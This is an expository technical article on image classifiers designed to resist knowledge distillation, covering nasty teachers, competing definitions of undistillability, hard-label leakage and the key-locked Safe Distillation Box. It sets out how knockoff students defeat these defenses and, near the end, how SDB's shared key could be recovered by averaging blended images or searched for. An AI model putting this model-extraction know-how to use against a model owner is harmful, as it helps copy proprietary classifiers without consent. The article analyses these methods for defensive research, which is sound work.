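# Classifiers designed to resist knowledge distillation: key-locked, sparse-output and information-minimizing teachers

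## What a student learns from a teacher's probabilities

Knowledge distillation trains one classifier, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed the technique to shrink models. A large network, or an average of several, is accurate but slow and needs a lot of computation to run. A small network trained on its outputs is often almost as accurate.

Distillation works just as well without the owner's consent. When a company sells access to an image classifier that returns a probability for every class, any customer can use those probabilities to train a copy, which researchers call a knockoff student. Since 2021, several groups have tried to build classifiers that stay accurate for ordinary users but make poor teachers. The information such a classifier has to suppress depends on what its probabilities contain.

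### Logits, soft labels and temperature

For each input, a neural classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. The full list of probabilities for one input is called a soft label. An interface that returns only the top class gives a hard label.

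In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave the technique its name, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that much of a teacher's value lies in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. A good classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. These probabilities also vary within a class. One handwritten 2 may look a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7, and soft labels record these resemblances, which hard labels leave out.

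However, these probabilities are tiny. Suppose a five-class classifier produces the logits 10, 6, 5, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.9754 | 0.54 |
| Dog | 6 | 0.0179 | 0.20 |
| Fox | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.16 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Ship | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |

At $T = 1$, the teacher gives nearly all the probability to "cat". Dividing the logits by 4 before the softmax keeps the ranking the same but gives the other classes more probability, which shows that this cat is somewhat like a dog, nearly as much like a fox, and not much like a truck or a ship.

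### The distillation loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Cross-entropy is the usual one. It takes the negative logarithm of each probability the student assigns and averages these, weighting each class by its share of the target distribution $p$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

With a true label $y$, all the target's weight sits on one class and the formula shrinks to $-\ln q_y$. A student that gives the right class a probability of 0.7 pays 0.36; one that gives it 0.1 pays 2.30. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy minus the part that no student could avoid, namely the target's own entropy:

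$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. Distillation combines the two measures. In the form that Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, give for it, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(y,q) + \lambda T^2 D(p_T\,\|\,q_T)$$

where $p_T$ and $q_T$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between true labels and teacher. At $\lambda = 1$ the true labels drop out altogether, so someone copying a classifier can manage with unlabeled images.

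The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes, because, as Hinton and colleagues showed, the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. They also showed that at very high temperatures the second term amounts to matching the teacher's logits one by one (once each set is centered on zero), while at lower temperatures the student largely ignores the most negative logits. The best temperature depends on the student. In their tests on the MNIST handwritten digits, a student with 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

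The cat example shows how temperature affects the loss. A student with logits 10, 0, 1, 5 and 6 is as sure of "cat" as the teacher but has the resemblances backwards. Its divergence from the teacher is only 0.13 at $T = 1$ but rises to 0.33 at $T = 4$, or 5.3 after multiplication by $T^2$, so training pushes hard to correct the mistake.

Two of Hinton and colleagues' MNIST results show most clearly how much a student can learn this way. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on true labels alone made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at $T = 20$, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias term for that class. It had learned to recognize 3s from the probability that the soft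 labels gave to "3" on images of other digits.

The loss has changed little since. Aizawa and Hayashi (2026) still start from it in *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching*, and they say the role of temperature is not fully understood. Zheng and Yang, for instance, trained better students by applying the temperature only to the teacher.

### Why hiding the logits does not help

An owner might hope to block all this by returning probabilities and keeping the logits private, since the temperature divides logits. It makes no difference. A student's trainer can raise each returned probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

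$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This is the power transform, which Zheng and Yang prove is equivalent to temperature scaling. Each returned probability is $e^{z_i}$ divided by a sum that is the same for every class. Raising it to the power $1/T$ gives $e^{z_i/T}$ divided by a power of that sum, and this common divisor cancels when the results are rescaled to sum to 1. For the cat, the fourth roots of the five probabilities are 0.994, 0.366, 0.285, 0.105 and 0.082. Dividing each by their total, about 1.83, gives back 0.54, 0.20, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04.

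Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, rely on this equivalence when they model an attacker who sees only a teacher's probabilities. The equivalence lets the student's side choose the temperature, so outputs that look uninformative at $T = 1$ offer no protection if they become informative at $T = 4$. Rounding does destroy information. An interface that rounded the cat's probabilities to three decimals would return zero for both truck and ship, and the student could not recover the original values by raising zero to a power.

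### Datasets and yardsticks

Most experiments in this field use four public image collections. CIFAR-10 has color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, automobile and bird. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the same size, in 100 classes. TinyImageNet has 120,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. ImageNet, the largest, has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

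To judge whether a teacher has taught anything, one needs a student that had no teacher. The usual choice is a student trained with label smoothing, which mixes the true label with a small share of the uniform distribution:

$$y_k^{LS} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With five classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing changes the target for the cat photograph to 0.92 for cat and 0.02 for each of the others. That target is soft, like a teacher's output, but it gives dog and ship the same probability. A student that does better with a teacher than with smoothed labels has therefore benefited from more than the softness of the targets. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, argued that distillation is worthwhile only if it beats label smoothing, which requires no teacher. Ye and colleagues apply the same standard to knockoff students.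 This test is stricter than comparison with plain training, at least when smoothing improves the student, which it does not always do.

Müller and colleagues also found an early sign that label smoothing can make a classifier more accurate but a worse teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. The researchers' explanation is that smoothing packs the training images of each class into a tight cluster, equally far from every other class, which erases information about which 2s look like 3s. Others dispute how general the effect is. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) contrasts the finding with later work by Shen and colleagues, who concluded that smoothing and distillation are compatible.

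Accuracy is not all that an honest customer pays for. Someone who acts on a classifier's output also wants its confidence to mean something. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by their top probability, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

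$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If only 70 of those 100 predictions were right, their bin would contribute a gap of 0.10. Guo and colleagues found the deep networks of their day badly overconfident, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. Müller and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.150 for a network trained on CIFAR-100. Setting the temperature to 1.9 reduced it to 0.021, and training with label smoothing instead reduced it to 0.024.

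Expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the top probability, so a defended classifier can scramble all the others without changing its ECE.

### The nasty teacher

The first classifier built specifically to resist distillation was the nasty teacher, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Undistillable*. They trained an ordinary network, froze it, and then trained a second network of the same architecture to classify correctly while moving its soft labels as far as possible from the first one's. In the notation above, with $p$ for the new network and $r$ for the frozen one, the loss is $H(y,p) - \omega\tau^2 D(p_\tau\,\|\,r_\tau)$. The minus sign makes the loss reward divergence from the frozen network, and the small weight $\omega$ (0.005 on CIFAR-100) keeps this term from doing much harm to accuracy. The resulting outputs had several peaks where a normal network has one,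 so a picture of a bird might also score high as a dog. The most striking result came on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 teacher, a standard mid-sized network, and a MobileNetV2 student, a light one. The student reached 69.12% accuracy when trained alone, 73.11% with a normal teacher and 3.45% with the nasty one, while the teacher's own accuracy fell only from 77.44% to 77.42%. Stronger students lost less accuracy, and a ResNet-18 student of the same teacher fell from 77.44% to 74.81%.

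Researchers soon found ways around this protection. In *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student of a nasty ResNet-18 from 7.13% to 66.62% by letting the teacher influence only the student's early layers. This was still below the 69.24% the student scored with no teacher. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) reworked the nasty outputs before training on them and brought the student to 71.06%, compared with 68.90% alone and 72.75% with an unprotected teacher. Ye and colleagues tested seven distillation methods on six pairings of nasty teacher and student, and in every pairing at least one method beat the label-smoothing student. The margins ranged from 0.09 to 1.5 percentage points, and the smallest are within the variation between training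 runs. Some methods still failed badly. In one pairing on CIFAR-100, two of the seven left the student at about 6% accuracy, compared with 72.65% with label smoothing, but someone copying a classifier can try several methods and keep the best result.

Pushing the nasty teacher's soft labels away from the normal ones makes them misleading but leaves information in them. One of Jandial and colleagues' procedures trained further networks to differ from the nasty teacher and averaged all their outputs. On CIFAR-100, the average had a KL divergence of 5.8 from the original, unprotected teacher, compared with 14.6 for the nasty teacher, so the resemblances between classes could still be recovered. If distorting the outputs is not enough, some information has to be removed, and later designers had to decide what to remove while leaving a classifier that people would still want to use.

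## What it means for a classifier to be undistillable

The nasty-teacher paper put the word "undistillable" in its title, but researchers disagree about what it means. They all compare a knockoff student with a reference student of the same architecture, and they consider the defense successful if the knockoff does no better. However, they use different reference students, so the same teacher can count as undistillable under one definition and not under another.

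### Three reference students

The simplest test, the scratch standard, compares the distilled student with one trained from scratch on true labels, without a teacher. Ma and colleagues used it for the nasty teacher. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2021) also used it in *Safe Distillation Box*, which describes a teacher that gives useful soft labels only to customers with a secret key. They report that students trained without the key perform worse than students trained from scratch.

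Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, chose the label-smoothing student as the reference and also made the role of the distillation method explicit. Ye and colleagues, who train teachers to minimize conditional mutual information, adopted their definition. A teacher is distillable with respect to a student $S$ if at least one method $m$ makes that student more accurate than label smoothing does:

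$$\exists\, m:\quad A_m(S) > A_{LS}(S)$$

Here $A_m(S)$ is the student's test accuracy after distillation by method $m$, and $A_{LS}(S)$ is its accuracy after training alone with label smoothing. A teacher is undistillable if no such method exists for any student. Yang and Ye use the weaker term "KD-resistant" for a teacher on which one particular method fails.

Ye and colleagues give two reasons for using label smoothing as the baseline. First, distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature goes to infinity, so a student of a distillable teacher should do at least as well as one trained with label smoothing. Second, label smoothing needs no teacher, so there is no incentive to make a knockoff that cannot beat it.

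The argument from incentives is the stronger of the two, because the argument from temperature holds for only one version of distillation. At a very high temperature, the teacher's probabilities approach the uniform distribution $u$. If the temperature applies only to the teacher, as Zheng and Yang recommend, the loss becomes $H(y,q) + \beta D(u\,\|\,q)$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the teacher. Apart from constants, this is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = \beta/(1+\beta)$. In the standard loss, the temperature also applies to the student, and the limit is logit matching. When Zheng and Yang trained a small network on CIFAR-100, label smoothing spread its probabilities out more than ordinary training did, while standard distillation at $T = 4$ made them more peaked.

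The remaining option is to compare the knockoff with a student trained only on the teacher's hard labels. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, make this comparison for a defense that alters the probabilities but never the top class. Under this hard-label standard, a teacher counts as undistillable if a student trained on its soft labels does no better than one trained only on its top predictions.

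### Who is copying, and with what data

The right reference depends on what the attacker could do without the soft labels.

Some attackers already have the labeled training set. Ma and colleagues describe a company that has the same data as the teacher's owner and hopes to improve its own model through distillation. Such an attacker can ignore the teacher, train students on the true labels with and without smoothing, and keep the better one. Smoothing usually helps, although in an experiment by Müller and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it slightly lowered the accuracy of a student with the older AlexNet architecture. The label-smoothing standard fits this attacker well as long as smoothing helps.

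A company with labeled data would discard the MobileNetV2 student that the nasty teacher ruined and use the one it could train without the teacher, which reaches 69% accuracy. It would also discard a knockoff that scored just below 69%, so a large drop below that level protects the teacher no better than a small one.

The other kind of attacker has images but no labels and needs the teacher to label every one. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* and describe this as the usual starting point. Ullah and Khojasteh assume an attacker of this kind who can query the teacher, choose any student architecture, and draw unlabeled images from the same distribution as the teacher's training data. The student trains only on the probabilities the teacher returns. This attacker can't train from scratch or use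 label smoothing, because both require true labels. Without useful soft labels, the attacker would train on the teacher's top predictions instead, so the hard-label standard is the appropriate one.

The scratch standard can give absurd results when the attacker has no labels. Ma and colleagues also tested their nasty teacher against a method that needs no real images because it trains a second network to generate them. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student reached 71.06% accuracy with a normal teacher and 65.67% with a nasty one. The same architecture reached 77.44% in their other experiments when trained on the real labeled images, so the scratch standard would count even the normal teacher as undistillable, although it had given someone with no data a classifier that was right 71% of the time. Ma and colleagues instead compared the nasty teacher's student with the normal teacher's student.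 This measures the damage done by the defense, but not whether the student is still useful to the attacker, as a classifier with 65.67% accuracy may be to someone who had none.

Many real attackers would have true labels for only some of their images, which puts them between these two cases. The fair baseline for them is the best student they could train without soft labels, using true labels where available and the teacher's top class elsewhere.

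### One knockoff student, three verdicts

Suppose a defended teacher is 80% accurate. A smaller student reaches 70% when trained from scratch, 72% with label smoothing, and 68% when trained on the teacher's hard labels. A knockoff trained only on the defended soft labels reaches 71%.

| Standard | Reference accuracy | Knockoff's margin | Verdict on the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 70% | +1 point | Fails |
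| Label smoothing | 72% | −1 point | Holds against this method |
| Hard labels | 68% | +3 points | Fails |

A company with labeled data gains nothing from this teacher, since it can reach 72% accuracy alone. Label smoothing would have helped it more than distillation, with less effort, even though the knockoff beat ordinary training. Someone without labels gets 71% from the teacher's soft labels but would have got only 68% from its top classes, so the defense has left information in the probabilities that adds three points of accuracy.

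The hard-label student scores below the one trained from scratch because an 80% accurate teacher mislabels about one in five new images. A teacher usually makes far fewer mistakes on its own training images. Müller and colleagues left the true labels out of their CIFAR-10 distillation experiments because their teacher was nearly perfect on its training images. An attacker who queries a teacher with its own training images therefore gets labels that nearly match the true ones, which narrows the gap between the scratch and hard-label standards.

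Suppose the owner strengthens the defense until the knockoff's accuracy falls to 67%. The defense then passes all three tests against this method, but the attacker without labels can still train on the top classes and get 68%.

All three standards concern accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish accuracy from fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. An 80% accurate teacher and a 71% accurate student could agree on as few as 51% of images or as many as 91%. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original.

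### Why testing a list of methods is not enough

Under Yang and Ye's definition, a teacher is distillable if even one method succeeds in distilling it. Failed attempts, however many, therefore can't prove that a teacher is undistillable, because an untried method might still work.

Yang and Ye reported, for example, that nasty teachers resisted the best earlier distillation methods. They then introduced Markov knowledge distillation, and the students it trained from the same teachers beat label smoothing. Even the earlier resistance depended on the networks tested. When Ye and colleagues tried different teacher-student pairings, a 2022 method brought a ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 to 79.26%, compared with 78.76% for label smoothing.

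The same caution applies to Ye and colleagues' own teachers, which they call "undistillable by all tested KD methods" in their abstract. In Yang and Ye's terms, each test shows KD-resistance to one method for a few students. These results are useful evidence, especially if the tested methods include some designed to break defenses, but they don't establish that the teachers are undistillable, because the definition covers every method and every student.

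Chance can also produce the opposite error, because the definition sets no minimum margin by which the knockoff must win. Suppose seven distillation methods and label smoothing all give a student the same true accuracy, and their scores differ only through random variation between training runs. Label smoothing would then score highest one time in eight, and the other seven times the teacher would count as distillable. A narrow win by the best of several methods is therefore weak evidence that a teacher is distillable unless it holds up across repeated runs.

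Showing that a classifier would resist even distillation methods not yet invented requires an argument about its outputs. Ye and colleagues offer part of one. If a teacher returned nearly the same probabilities for every image of a class, its soft labels would add little to the class name, and training on them would resemble label smoothing. They conclude only that such a teacher is likely to be undistillable. They also warn that tightly grouped outputs are not enough, because label smoothing may produce them too, and teachers trained with label smoothing were still distillable in their experiments.

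If an interface returns only the top class, an attacker gets only hard labels and cannot benefit from soft labels, whatever method it uses. But hard labels are often enough to train a decent copy.

### Hard labels always leak

A useful classifier has to get the top class right most of the time, and an attacker can discard the rest of the output. If a defense changes the probabilities but never the top class, an attacker who keeps only the top class for each image gets the same labels that an unprotected teacher would have supplied. Those labels train an equally good student. Ullah and Khojasteh call this student's accuracy a floor that every classification interface shares.

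Training a student on only the teacher's top class, known as hard labels, is itself a distillation method. A teacher that preserves its top predictions therefore cannot make *every* distilled student worse than the hard-label student. At best, it can ensure that none does better. If soft labels produce a much worse student than hard labels do, an attacker who notices will switch to hard labels. The attacker can detect the difference without true labels by setting some queries aside and checking how often each student agrees with the teacher's top class.

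A student trained on the teacher's hard labels can also beat the label-smoothing standard. A company might have 50,000 labeled images and a million unlabeled ones. A student trained with label smoothing would learn only from the labeled images, while a student given the teacher's top class for each unlabeled image could train on all of them. With 21 times as many images, the second student might well do better even if a fifth of the new labels were wrong. An accurate teacher can therefore be undistillable in Yang and Ye's sense only if the student has to learn from a fixed set of images.

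Researchers knew about this leak before the nasty teacher appeared. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) notes that hiding the probabilities, or altering them without changing the top class, gives limited protection because attackers can still train on the top prediction. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) demonstrates model theft without the probabilities or the original training data. It also cites theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who argued that "model extraction is inevitable" for a reasonably accurate model, even if the owner adds randomness to the answers.

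Recovering a network's exact parameters from hard labels is harder. Earlier work in cryptography showed how to do this in polynomial time, meaning the effort grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this does not always hold. The attack may need to observe certain neurons switching on or off, which becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. This difficulty does little to prevent distillation, since a knockoff student only has to imitate the teacher's answers.

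The owner can only make hard labels less useful by returning some wrong ones. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), a paper on classifiers for data arranged as networks, tests a defense that changes each prediction with 10% probability. The paper's own attack still outperformed the other attacks under this defense. The defense also makes predictions less accurate for honest customers. It would reduce the accuracy of the teacher in the invented case from 80% to about 72%.

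An owner who will not give wrong answers can remove only the extra benefit of soft labels. Suppose the student would reach 75% with an unprotected version of that teacher. Under a perfect defense, the attacker without labels would lose seven points, because hard labels still give 68%, and the company with labeled data would lose three, because label smoothing gives 72%. The extra benefit may be small even without a defense. Ullah and Khojasteh's undefended CIFAR teachers put so much probability on the top class that students learned almost nothing more from their soft labels than from their hard labels.

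## Teachers that teach only students who hold a key

A nasty teacher harms every student trained on its outputs, including those its owner wants to help. For example, a company might license a classifier to a partner that needs a smaller version for phones, but want to prevent anyone else from making one. The Safe Distillation Box (SDB) is designed to do both with one network. Anyone can send the network an ordinary image and get an accurate prediction. A customer with a secret key alters the image first, and the network then returns soft labels that are good for training a student.

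Jingwen Ye and colleagues, who designed SDB, believed it was the first method of its kind. (Linfeng Ye leads the separate group that minimizes conditional mutual information.)

### How the key works

The key $\kappa$ is an image of random colored noise, the same size as the classifier's inputs. The customer blends it into an image $x$ pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\kappa$$

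In the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the blended image is the average of the picture and the key. A pixel with brightness 200 in the picture and 60 in the key becomes 130. Every image is blended with the same key. A ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-100 classified 78.24% of plain images correctly but only 19.69% of blended ones, so an SDB network has to be trained on both kinds.

A customer with the key then distills almost as usual. The student sees the plain image and the teacher sees the blended one:

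$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, s(x)) + \alpha\, D_T[s(x), f(\tilde x)]$$

Here $s$ is the student, $f$ is the locked teacher, $D_T$ is the KL divergence between two networks' probabilities at temperature $T$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the teacher. The student trains only on images without the key, so it works on ordinary images after training. Someone without the key has to use the same loss with $f(x)$ in place of $f(\tilde x)$.

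The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a network's training so that it behaves normally unless a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. A classifier with a backdoor might read every stop sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. SDB's key is a trigger planted by the model's owner. Unlike a typical trigger, which changes the top class, the key is meant to keep the top class the same and change the probabilities below it.

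### The three losses

Training needs a normal, already trained network $g$ as a reference. The locked teacher $f$ then minimizes the sum of three losses. The classification loss asks for the right answer with and without the key:

$$L_{cls} = H(y, f(x)) + H(y, f(\tilde x))$$

The disturbance loss acts only on plain images:

$$L_{dis} = -\omega\, D_{\tau}[g(x), f(x)] + \omega\, D_1[f(\tilde x), f(x)]$$

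The first term of the loss comes from the nasty teacher and rewards soft labels that differ from the normal network's, with a temperature $\tau$ of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. The second term limits how far the predictions drift by pulling the outputs for a plain image toward the outputs for the same image with the key.

These two terms conflict, but a compromise is possible because they apply at different temperatures. Two soft labels can agree closely at $T = 1$ and still differ greatly at a higher temperature, as with the student that had the cat's resemblances backwards. The disturbance loss can therefore work mainly by changing the small probabilities. In the sample outputs that Ye and colleagues plot at $T = 4$, the locked soft labels keep the right top class but give a high probability to an unrelated class.

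The preservation loss acts only on blended images:

$$L_{kp} = \|f_\tau(\tilde x) - g_\tau(x)\|^2 + \eta L_{aug}$$

The first part compares probabilities at temperature $\tau$. It trains the locked teacher to give, for a blended image, the soft label that the normal network gives for the plain one. The second part is meant to make the keyed outputs even better for teaching than the normal network's:

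$$L_{aug} = -D_{T'}[g(x), f(\tilde x)] + D_{T'}[h(x), f(\tilde x)]$$

Here $h$ is an untrained network with random weights. Ye and colleagues describe this loss as a search for knowledge that the normal network lacks, with $h$ limiting the search. They let $T'$ go to infinity, at which point the divergences turn into squared differences between logits. Writing $f$, $g$ and $h$ for the three networks' logits, the loss becomes

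$$-\tfrac12\|g-f\|^2 + \tfrac12\|h-f\|^2 = f\cdot(g-h) + \text{terms without } f$$

The squares of $f$ cancel. The remaining terms push down the logits of the classes that $g$ rates higher than $h$ does, by an amount that does not depend on $f$. Suppose $h$'s logits are all near zero and $f$ starts out equal to $g$. A small step then changes the cat's logits from 10, 6, 5, 1 and 0 to 9, 5.4, 4.5, 0.9 and 0, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.11. So the "search for knowledge" at least begins by flattening the soft labels. This fits the plotted examples, in which the keyed outputs are smoother than the normal network's. The expression also has no minimum, so the other losses have to keep it from decreasing without bound.

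| Loss | On a plain image | On an image blended with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fit the true label | Fit the true label |
| Disturbance | Move away from the normal soft label at high temperature, stay near the keyed one at $T = 1$ | – |
| Preservation | – | Match the normal soft label, then flatten it |

The columns are linked because one set of weights has to process both kinds of image. Ye and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 teacher and a small plain convolutional network (CNN) as the student. The CNN reached 86.57% accuracy from scratch. With the full design, it reached 85.15% without the key and 88.45% with it. Without the preservation loss, the figures were 83.01% and 84.55%, so even customers with the key would have done better training from scratch. The disturbance had also affected the blended images. Adding the preservation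 loss raised accuracy without the key by 2.14 points, although Ye and colleagues write that it also reduces what a student can learn without the key.

### Results with and without the key

The clearest results are on CIFAR-100. All figures are the student's accuracy in percent.

| Teacher | Student | From scratch | Normal teacher | SDB, no key | SDB, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 68.92 | 72.67 | 60.83 | 73.68 |
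| ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.26 | 74.39 | 64.15 | 74.88 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 78.24 | 79.24 | 75.75 | 79.86 |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 68.92 | 72.23 | 61.63 | 73.50 |
| ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.26 | 74.29 | 70.34 | 74.77 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.24 | 79.57 | 75.68 | 80.22 |

The MobileNetV2 student of the ResNet-18 teacher scores nearly 13 points higher with the key than without it. The student with the key beats the student of a normal teacher by one point, while the one without it scores eight points below a student trained from scratch. The pattern holds in all six rows, although the shortfall from training from scratch ranges from 0.9 to 8.1 points for students without the key.

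The gap between students with and without the key depends on the preservation loss, which two simpler designs lacked. When Ye and colleagues only trained the ResNet-18 teacher to accept blended images, the MobileNetV2 student reached 73.17% without the key and 73.20% with it, so the key made almost no difference. When they added the nasty teacher's loss on plain images, the student reached 68.12% without the key and 68.89% with it, so students did poorly even with the key.

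The lock contributes little to the extra point of accuracy that students with the key gain over a normal teacher's students. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a network with the flattening loss but no key. The teacher's accuracy fell from 78.09% to 77.07%, while its MobileNetV2 student's rose from 72.87% to 73.82%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the CNN student's accuracy from 88.06% to 89.22%, above the 88.45% it reached with the full SDB and the key. An owner who only wanted to help partners could therefore use the flattening loss without a lock.

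The lock has less to protect on CIFAR-10, where a normal ResNet-18 teacher raised the CNN's accuracy by 1.5 points but left two small residual networks, ResNetC-20 and ResNetC-32, slightly less accurate than training from scratch. In the published paper, all four students without the key score below their from-scratch baselines. The preprint by Ye and colleagues put the ResNetC-32 student without the key at 93.22%, above its baseline of 93.04%, but the published table gives 91.22%. The preprint's result would have been the lock's most obvious failure, but the published figure is the one to use.

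The teacher is modestly less accurate than a normal network. On CIFAR-100, a normal ResNet-18 reaches 78.24% accuracy, while the teacher reaches 77.30% on plain images and 74.43% on blended ones. Every customer therefore loses about one point, and key holders who just want a prediction are better off without the key. The outputs on blended images are less accurate but train a student better. This can happen because the student also trains on true labels, which can correct some of the teacher's mistakes, and because it receives the clean image while the teacher receives one obscured by noise.

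### Testing the lock on its own numbers

Ye and colleagues concluded from two tests that SDB is robust. In the first, they trained the CNN student by distillation on CIFAR-10 at different temperatures. The student's baseline accuracy when trained from scratch was again 86.57%.

| Temperature | Student of a normal teacher | Student of SDB, no key | Student of SDB, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.25 | 87.20 | 87.25 |
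| 4 | 87.71 | 85.15 | 88.45 |
| 8 | 87.48 | 85.72 | 88.11 |
| 16 | 87.59 | 86.25 | 88.39 |

The lock works best at $T = 4$, the temperature used in its training. At $T = 1$ it has almost no effect. The unkeyed student scores 0.05 points below the student of a normal teacher and 0.63 points above one trained from scratch, so SDB fails for this student by Ye and colleagues' own standard.

Whoever trains the student chooses the temperature, so the fair comparison uses the best result in each column. A knockoff student reaches 87.20% with the locked teacher and 87.71% with a normal one, so the lock lowers its accuracy by about half a point. Holding the key adds 1.25 points, much less than the 3.3-point difference at $T = 4$. An attacker with labeled data can find the best temperature without inside knowledge by training a student at each temperature and keeping the one that does best on held-out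 images.

This may happen because the second term of the disturbance loss pulls the unkeyed soft labels toward the keyed ones at temperature 1. A student trained at $T = 1$ learns mostly from the large probabilities, which this term keeps close to their keyed values. The owner could weaken the term, but it protects the predictions that ordinary customers pay for.

The opposite conclusion also calls for caution, because this result comes from one small student on an easy dataset. The table gives a single figure per setting with no error range, and training runs can easily differ by half a point. At $T = 1$ even the normal teacher improves on training from scratch by only 0.68 points, so the lock had little benefit to remove. CIFAR-100, where the lock looked strongest, would be a more interesting case, but the main paper reports no student trained there at $T = 1$ and none trained only on the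 locked teacher's top classes.

The second test tried three random keys in place of the real one. The resulting students reached 85.24%, 83.57% and 85.72%, compared with 87.25% for the real key. The 87.25% matches the keyed result at $T = 1$ in the temperature test, where the keyed result at $T = 4$ was 88.45%. If the random-key test used $T = 1$, all three wrong keys were worse than no key, and an attacker would do better without one.

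Three guesses are also very few. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), which describes a classifier that loses its accuracy without the right key, averages its wrong-key results over 1,000 random key sets. But we would learn little from more guesses, because a key for CIFAR images consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and nobody expects to guess it by chance.

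An attacker would do better to search for the key than to guess at random. The locked teacher classifies 93.35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when they carry the real key, while a normal network classifies 43.94% of the same blended images correctly. If the locked teacher is similarly inaccurate with wrong keys, an attacker could start from noise, make small changes, and keep those that raise the teacher's accuracy. The search might need many queries, and it might get stuck. Random guessing does not test whether SDB meets one of its stated design goals, that nobody should be able to learn the key from the network.

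SDB's evaluation also lacks stronger distillation methods. Linfeng Ye and colleagues tested seven such methods against a range of earlier defenses and found that at least one method defeated each defense, but they did not include SDB.

### One key for everybody

A secret that many customers share is hard to keep. SDB makes this worse, because the key is easy to recover from its use. Anyone who sees a single image both before and after blending can compute it:

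$$\kappa = 2\tilde x - x$$

Someone who intercepts only the blended images can do nearly as well. Averaging many of them blurs the pictures together but leaves the noise, which is the same in every image. Twice this average, minus the average of ordinary images of the same sort, gives the key. If a given pixel's brightness varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60, on a scale from 0 to 255, the error after $n$ images is about $60/\sqrt{n}$, so 900 images would reveal the key to within about two brightness levels. Encrypting the connection would stop outsiders from doing this, but not a customer's own employees or contractors.

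A leaked key is also hard to replace. The key is part of what the network learned, so the owner cannot cancel it like a password. Replacing it requires more training and sending the new key to every honest customer. If all customers hold the same noise image, the owner cannot tell from a leaked copy who leaked it.

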